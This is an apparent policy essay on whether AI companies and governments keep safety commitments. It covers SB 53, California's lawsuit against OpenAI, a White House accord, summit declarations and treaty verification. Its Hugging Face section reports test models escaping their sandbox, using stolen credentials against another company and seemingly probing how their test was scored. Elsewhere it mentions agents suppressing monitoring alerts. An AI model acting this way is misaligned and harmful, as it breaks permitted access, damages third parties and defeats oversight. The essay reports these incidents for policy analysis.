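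The managerial view can explain much of this, since the rule was arguably unclear and the measurement difficult. But OpenAI interpreted the rule in its own favour just as it began to constrain the company. The matter would have ended there under a voluntary policy, whereas SB 53 meant a court could decide what the framework meant, but only if the attorney general brought a case. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

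### The break-in at Hugging Face

California's first big case against a frontier developer over the behaviour of its AI agents grew out of an accident that SB 53 did not cover. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers, and it confined them to a "sandbox", an isolated environment. The sandbox had one opening, an internal service that fetched software from public libraries. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to spread through OpenAI's internal systems to a computer connected to the internet. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, partly with stolen credentials.

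OpenAI at first said the models had been looking for the answers to their test. METR investigated independently and reported in August that the models' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services, but not to the public. According to KQED, the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The law therefore required nothing of OpenAI after one of the most serious known failures to contain an AI system.

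OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, five days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. Hugging Face was already investigating, so silence might not have protected OpenAI for long. The day before that disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Exposure seems to have made several companies more open, at least briefly, although outsiders can't tell how many escapes remain secret.

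In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but the wording would apparently leave out agents that attack only their own developer's computers. California says that also happened at OpenAI.

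### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta had said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reported. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances. It does not cite SB 53. (The unfair competition law also reaches business practices that break some other statute, so SB 53 could still play a part.)

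The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and put growth ahead of safety. It says OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices at issue.

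OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI takes misaligned behaviour seriously and had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the company would keep sharing information with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

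Other companies' failures would not excuse OpenAI if it misled the public, but they are relevant to whether it could have done better. If every leading developer loses control of agents in testing, some of the difficulty is technical, and a court order to "do it safely" may be hard to obey. Other evidence suggests that motive played a part. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security months before the attack, and that executives had called for faster testing.

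The deception claim is the part of the suit that matters most for safety commitments in general. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran its experiments under strict control and constant monitoring. If the argument succeeds, a company could face penalties for a public assurance that no AI law required it to give. Deception claims work best against statements about what a company already does, because those are either true or false when the company makes them. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, since a company can sincerely intend to keep it and later change its mind. The clauses that Anthropic and OpenAI removed from their pause pledges were promises about the future.

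Private plaintiffs have also brought a class action over the same attack. It relies on California's law against computer intrusion and argues that OpenAI is liable even if its agents acted on their own. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. Such liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm whether or not it has promised to, but plaintiffs can normally sue only after the harm has happened.

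### An accord that is "morally binding"

While California moved towards a lawsuit, the federal government chose an agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which now belongs to SpaceX) signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signers. The commitment has four parts:

1. Technical controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
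2. An internal team with enough authority to keep models from hacking or otherwise entering systems they should not.
3. An assessment by an external auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board that reviews the company's progress.

The White House announced no means of enforcement. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed them with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. These are the terms that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports from the White House statement:

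| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent board members meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

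None of these deadlines had fallen due in early December 2026, so nobody can yet say whether companies have met them. Compliance will be fairly easy to check, since it depends on whether a company has an auditor. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every December deadline without having been audited, and in the last item the signers promise only to "aim" at a meeting. The accord also requires little change from some signers. Anthropic, for example, already had METR staff working inside the company.

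The voluntary accord nevertheless goes further on auditing than the laws of California and New York, which rely on companies' own reports. The Illinois legislature passed a bill, SB 315, that could close this gap by requiring independent audits, and the governor had said he would sign it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

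Supporters of the accord make a practical case. Frontier models are complicated, and Trump argued that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start rather than the last word. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but warned that other questions remained open (Londono (2026), *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). The accord has also moved quickly. The parties set dates about nine weeks after signing, while Congress was deadlocked.

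Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center took the opposite view on NPR, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the harm from unsafe decisions. His argument concerns the companies' motives, which better in-house expertise would not change.

Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She said they also need measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about a failed check, and a rule that makes companies fix what the testers find. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, adds that without such leverage an evaluation is only a gesture of good faith. The accord lets each company hire its own auditor, the arrangement that produced many false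 readings in Gujarat, and the published deadlines don't cover what happens after a bad report.

Some signers say they want compulsory checks. OpenAI has backed a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to give outside evaluators access to their work. OpenAI risks little by supporting the bill while it is far from passing. But one would also expect this support from a company willing to be audited if its rivals had to be audited too.

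The government can have influence even when no penalty is listed. When the Super Intelligence Force began work in October, it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The companies had reason to take the warning seriously because of what had happened to two of them in June.

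### Requests from a government that can give orders

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had until 1 August to design a framework under which developers could show the government such models before release. Fortune (2026) reports that this early access would last up to 30 days. The order expressly creates no power to license models or demand clearance, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

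Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used another power, export control, against two models Anthropic had just launched, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Citing national security, it issued a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. The company understood the government's concern to be a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It disputed the decision, saying the technique exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

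About two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). Officials would reportedly approve access customer by customer. OpenAI agreed and described the limited preview as voluntary, at the government's request. It released the model more widely in July, after further technical tests and talks. A White House official then said that no permission had been "required or granted" and that such decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

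The official may be right about the law. But OpenAI had just watched the government take a rival's best models off the market, and it could expect something similar if it refused. On the enforcement view, that visible punishment made the next threat credible without anyone having to state it. OpenAI may also have shared the government's concern or wanted good relations with a large customer, and a two-week delay is bearable. Even so, it immediately gave up revenue on a new model, and no company is known to have done that because of the White House or Seoul pledges.

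Supporters of the managerial view would see a weakness in this kind of pressure. A company cannot follow a standard it doesn't know, and the government kept the testing framework confidential. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish it. In their letter (ARI (2026)), they accept that some details may need to stay secret, but argue that the public should know the standards by which officials could restrict access to a powerful technology, that Congress needs to know those standards to write good laws, and that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones.

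Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a restriction served safety. If officials can hold back a model without publishing their reasons, they can treat two similar models differently, and a company may learn to please officials instead of reducing risks. A court can at least require California to give its reasons. The tests also focus on hacking, so a model could pass them and still be dangerous in other ways.

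### Whether law makes companies promise less

Once a framework is enforceable, a prosecutor can quote any firm commitment in it against the company. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to replace "we will" with "we may" and to remove anything it might not manage. SB 53 encourages this because it penalizes developers for breaking their own strict rules but not for having lax ones.

Some evidence fits this worry. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one document to comply with the law and another for their own policy, which lets them put their more ambitious statements in the policy document, where they are less likely to be binding. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pause pledges by mid-2026, a few months after SB 53 took effect.

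Competition explains the weaker pause pledges at least as well as the law does, though. OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53, and Anthropic's published reasons for dropping the halt were rivals, unclear thresholds and slow governments. The law may even have widened the range of risks that companies promise to assess, since OpenAI's legal document covers loss of control, which its voluntary one does not.

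The danger to candour looks more serious. Boone reports that California's suit draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including a statement that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and a research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers can see that a frank report may be used against the company that published it, so they have a reason to publish less if disclosure stays optional. A duty to report escapes would remove the advantage of staying silent, provided someone could detect companies that failed to report.

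The risk of shallow promises is smaller where a company's legal duties do not depend on how it words its promises. A European developer that deleted half its framework would still have to give the AI Office an assessment of the same risks, and could still be fined for failing to reduce them. But the office has had the power to impose fines only since August 2026, and it has yet to show that it will use that power against a company whose models European businesses want.

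## The record of governments' own AI pledges

The governments that regulate AI companies have also made commitments to one another about AI. No attorney general can sue them over a summit declaration, and most of these commitments require so little that breaking one would take deliberate effort.

### What the summits promised

Since 2023 governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. None of the summit declarations is legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has also drawn up an AI convention that will bind the states that ratify it. In much of these texts governments only recognise a problem or welcome cooperation, but they made at least one promise at each summit that is specific enough to examine.

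| Text | Promise | Depth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Support international research on the safety of frontier models | Low | Kept |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Develop shared thresholds for severe risks, with proposals ready for the Paris summit | Moderate | Not kept |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | An observatory of AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency | Low | Kept |
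| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | A shared "Trusted AI Commons" | Low | Impossible to judge |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Bring national law and practice into line after ratifying | Moderate, with large exemptions | Not in force at the end of 2025 |

The Bletchley promise mainly required governments to lend experts, and its best-known result is a regular scientific review of AI risks. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, more than 100 independent experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the 2026 edition. A government that nominates an expert can still ignore the review's findings.

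The Seoul promise of shared risk thresholds went further, because a government could use them to judge when its own companies' models had become too dangerous. The ministers called it an ambition, so they could argue that they had promised nothing. The Paris summit produced no such thresholds, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that a November 2026 declaration still contains no shared risk limits.

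The difficulty of measuring these risks partly excuses the ministers, but they could still have agreed on a provisional number. The EU had already put one into law. As Scholefield and colleagues point out, its AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as a systemic risk. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but the EU's example suggests that a lack of agreement held the ministers back more than an inability to set a number.

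About 60 countries signed the Paris summit's statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text covered national security too little, so its refusal does not mean it wanted weaker safety promises. The energy observatory opened two months later and may be useful, but it doesn't restrict what anyone builds.

The Trusted AI Commons from New Delhi is harder to assess, because a shared collection exists once it holds a few tools, even if nobody uses them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, planned to contribute to the Commons alongside work on its own catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

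The Council of Europe's convention has more legal force than any of the declarations, but to take effect it needs five ratifications, three of them from the organisation's members. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention exempts national security activities and lets each state decide how to deal with private companies, so a state that ratifies it may not have to place new duties on a frontier developer.

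### What happened to the safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and in Seoul ten countries and the EU agreed to link such bodies in a network. Governments have since removed the word "safety" from all three names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

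No government had promised to keep its institute's name, and the institutes' work continued. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American centre had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and that in May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But the executive order of June 2026 put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the government's early access to models. The centre's parent agency is only consulted, and it is unclear whether the new arrangement will use the centre's tests. An institute can therefore survive, and even test more models, while losing influence over how the government uses the results.

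### How the G7 scores its members

The most systematic measurements of compliance come from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. Its analysts select about 20 of the commitments that G7 leaders make at each annual summit and search public documents and news reports for action taken afterwards. They give each of the seven countries and the EU +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for inaction or for doing the opposite. They average the scores and convert them to percentages:

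percentage = 50 × (average score + 1).

At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, members committed to sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI. Six members complied fully and two partly, for an average score of 0.75, which is published as 88 percent. That is higher than the 75 percent of members that fully complied. If every member had only begun work, the published figure would be 50 percent.

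| Summit | AI commitment | Full compliance | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apulia, 2024 | Make AI foster inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 7 of 8 | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 6 of 8 | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI for secure, affordable energy systems and supply chains | 6 of 8 | 88% |

These results come from the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) and the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026). Average compliance across all the commitments assessed was 92 percent for Apulia and 80 percent for Kananaskis.

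None of the three AI promises concerns dangerous models. Governments promised to spread AI, which most of them wanted to do anyway, and the score does not subtract what they would have done without the promise. The sample is also small. Scott, in *G7 France*, reports that just over 67 percent of the 70 technology commitments in 2025, or about 47, were about AI, and the analysts scored only the two in the table. A larger sample would have revealed little about safety, because the leaders said little about it. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, observe that the governance of leading AI models was mostly absent from the Kananaskis discussions.

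The scores are more useful for distinguishing inability to comply from unwillingness. Between December 2024 and May 2025, as Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, the American score on the Apulia commitments fell from 95 to 75 percent, while no other member's score fell. The change most likely reflects different priorities, since the United States had not become poorer or less competent in five months. The new administration still received full marks on the AI commitment.

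### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 has kept at least one promise about checking AI developers. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it produced the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The following year its leaders promised a way to monitor who applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025. The governments had promised only a place for companies to publish reports voluntarily.

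Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* records that thirteen companies pledged at the launch to take part. The first round closed on 15 April. The OECD's public register has reports from twelve of them by 23 April, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon's appeared on 31 October. All thirteen reported in the end, a better record than companies achieved on the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul.

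The second round has gone less well so far. When the OECD released a simpler version in May 2026, more than 50 organisations pledged to complete a report, and the OECD encouraged them to do so by 1 September (OECD, 2026). By late November about 20 of them had a new report on the register, but Amazon and Mistral did not. Since the OECD accepts reports at any time, those without a new report are late for its next review but have not clearly broken their pledge.

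Participation has still grown, from 25 reports published in 2025 to 35 in 2026. The newer participants include the Paris transport operator RATP, and a Korean preparatory school has reported in both years. But Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, which include some of the companies that matter most, have never reported.

The OECD publishes each report in full without reviewing or verifying it. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's 100 largest companies, a company doesn't have to say which AI risks it faces or which of its precautions addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its procedures at length without naming any risk. A lack of means doesn't explain this gap well, because the OECD could ask companies to report against existing catalogues of AI safeguards. But a more demanding questionnaire might discourage companies from reporting, since they do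 so voluntarily.

The G7's own interest also seems to be fading. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from the June 2026 summit in Évian did not mention the Hiroshima process, although ministers had met only weeks earlier, when the OECD launched the new version.

### Promises between Washington and Beijing

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the two governments had never said together before. The promise required almost no change from the United States, because its 2022 nuclear policy review already required human involvement. Neither government has much reason to hand this decision to a machine, though one that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want automatic retaliation.

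Neither government can check whether the other is complying, since few states would show a rival the software in their nuclear command system. The pledge's wording is also unclear about cases where an officer has only a few minutes to approve a computer's recommendation. The officer is formally in control, even if the computer has in practice made the decision. Nothing public suggests a breach, but compliance is impossible to judge.

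Talks resumed in 2026 under Trump. After Trump visited Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed only a dialogue between the governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had signed no agreement. When Trump was asked what guardrails he had discussed with Xi, he answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", as quoted in The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*.

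In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He was describing the presidents' own meeting, so his account does not show whether the dialogue had met on time.

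The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement, because armies already use AI in ways unrelated to nuclear weapons. It is also much vaguer. In remarks to CNBC quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), Bessent ruled out autonomy for "major military actions", but each side can decide for itself which actions are major. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

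The United States and China have also come to AI talks with different aims. At their first official dialogue on AI, in 2024, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and concentrated on AI safety and critical technologies. China seemed to treat the talks more as a way to stabilise the overall relationship, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A government with that aim benefits from holding the meeting regardless of what the meeting produces.

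China may since have gained a stronger interest in the substance. An analyst in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thinks Beijing worries that American companies will develop powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them, leaving its networks exposed. The same analyst expects China to keep racing to deploy AI agents. The most promising subject is probably keeping dangerous models from terrorists, which Bessent raised in May. Neither government wants terrorists to obtain such a model, so each would gain from keeping its promise even if the other were careless. The same is not true of promises to limit their own armed forces.

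### The declarations of late 2026

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. First reports named six. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI also signed. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although Bessent joined the discussion. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

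Parts of the Paris Call are more specific than earlier declarations. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. This covers the kind of testing that California's law left out, and in which OpenAI lost control of its agents in July. Governments promise confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without retaliation, and the signers agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

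Other passages in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) qualify the more demanding commitments. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which requires little where an authority has set none. The text refers to the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" but gives no dates. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

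The whistleblower channels will be a good early test of whether governments keep their pledges. Opening one takes a small office and perhaps a change to employment law, so a rich signatory that has done nothing after a year or two could hardly blame a lack of resources.

Britain wants a broader agreement when it chairs the G20, which includes China and the United States, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four parts of Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice and intervene when it does not. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is used for good and kept out of the wrong hands.

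Governments could carry out the second and third parts now, but the first may be beyond anyone's ability. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's own AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. If so, a government could be confident of keeping this promise only by stopping the development of such systems, which the compact does not propose.

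Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The British government has set its institute the task of publishing details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported. This is a request, so governments would not break a promise by ignoring it. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, long before the deadline. The UN's new forum on AI governance, which first met in Geneva in July, has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027.

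### Lack of means and lack of will among governments

More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the Geneva meeting. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most others put safety first. Many governments have good reason to put capacity first. A UN scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. Sierra Leone can't train frontier models, so a promise to limit their training would hardly change what it does. If it is slow to test models or set up an incident office, the managerial remedies of money, training and shared expertise fit the problem well.

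The leading powers have chosen which international AI efforts to support. The United States has a testing centre with access to models from five leading developers, but it signed neither the Paris summit's statement nor the Paris Call. It did gather 34 other countries behind a joint statement that favours growth. China has been building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026. Refusing to sign is not a breach, and it is more honest than signing without meaning to comply, but it limits what an agreement among the remaining countries can achieve.

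Britain also has expertise and money, and its recent budget put another £500 million into cyber defence, protecting public services and testing frontier AI. But the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could impose duties on one leading developer on its own. Its caution is understandable if it fears driving the company away, but the effect resembles a competitor clause because Britain's regulation of its own industry depends on other countries agreeing to regulate theirs.

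### What checking a deeper agreement would take

It is easy to check whether a government has opened an office or published a report, but compliance with an agreement to limit the training of powerful models would be much harder to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides that task into stages.

Inspectors would start by finding the specialised chips that train AI. They could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They might also verify the rough location of newer chips by timing their responses to a set of distant servers, provided nobody can extract the secret key that identifies each chip. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the few factories that make them to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to spot.

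The inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. One method is compute accounting, in which the data centre records its work and inspectors repeat samples of it on computers both sides trust, then add up the hours that nobody has verified. If those hours are too few for a forbidden training run, the centre has complied.

Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations and each chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second. A forbidden run would then need about 560,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 such chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to verify more than 92 percent of its activity to rule out a violation, or more than 99 percent if it had 100,000 chips. Even if inspectors verified 95 percent of the smaller centre's work each month, the unverified chip-hours would add up to enough for a forbidden run within two months.

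A simpler safeguard would restrict how much data can enter or leave a small group of chips. The chips could still run a model that answers users' questions, but they could not work efficiently with other chips in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, any one of which could in principle catch a violation by itself.

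| Layer | How it would work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of its own activity | Unsolved security problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted check data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments test whether the declared work adds up | Needs trusted computers for the analysis |
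| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Other parties cannot easily confirm the findings |

The last three could begin with relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise judged in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, though they thought engineers might design and test one add-on device for existing chips in under two years.

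Several layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of detecting a violation (an invented figure), all six together would detect it 88 percent of the time, and the three that rely on people would detect it 66 percent of the time. But those three are not really independent, because a government could weaken all of them at once by letting only a few trusted staff know a project's real purpose, as the Soviet Union did at one of its germ weapons institutes.

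Better detection technology would not close every gap. Inspectors might confirm that a model stayed below a computing limit that no longer matched the danger. Baker and colleagues also warn that careless verification could expose secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs it. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace methods that are not ready. Governments could start counting chips now if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in.

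### One draft treaty's answer to a breach

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would use such methods. The treaty would halt progress, possibly for decades, towards AI smarter than humans at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that such AI would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current techniques.

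Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about four years to reach the upper threshold but about two weeks to reach the lower one. The chip limit would therefore do far more to prevent banned runs than to prevent unapproved ones. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because they would let developers achieve more with fewer operations.

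Members would first respond to a breach with diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, they could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden work. Countries outside the treaty would face chip export controls from the start, and the same escalation if they tried to build superintelligence.

This is almost purely the enforcement view, and it would probably work best against countries that depend on the two leaders for chips and trade. It is much less clear who would punish the leaders. Each could threaten to resume its own programme, but resuming it would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop. If one disrupted the other's data centres, it could start a war between nuclear powers. Russia's conduct under the chemical weapons and missile treaties suggests that a great power can often withstand the milder penalties.

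Supporters can reply that the leaders would need little policing if both believed the treaty's premise, since they would then be in an assurance game, in which each prefers to halt as long as the other does. But the premise is disputed, and a government that thinks the risk is small may see a halt as a chance to pull ahead in secret. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and that the longer governments waited, the less effective it would be, because AI would have advanced further. They therefore also propose introducing it in stages.

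Scholefield and colleagues prefer a conditional treaty, which would let developers train models above a computing threshold if they passed audits of the model, its security and the company's governance. A network of national institutes could pause development when the risk was unacceptable. Governments might accept this more readily than a ban, but they would have to give the institutes a power that no institute has today. Safety tests are also a weak basis for deciding whether to pause development, since the British institute has said that they cannot certify a system as safe. An institute would often have to choose between stopping a rich country's leading company on inconclusive evidence and letting it continue.
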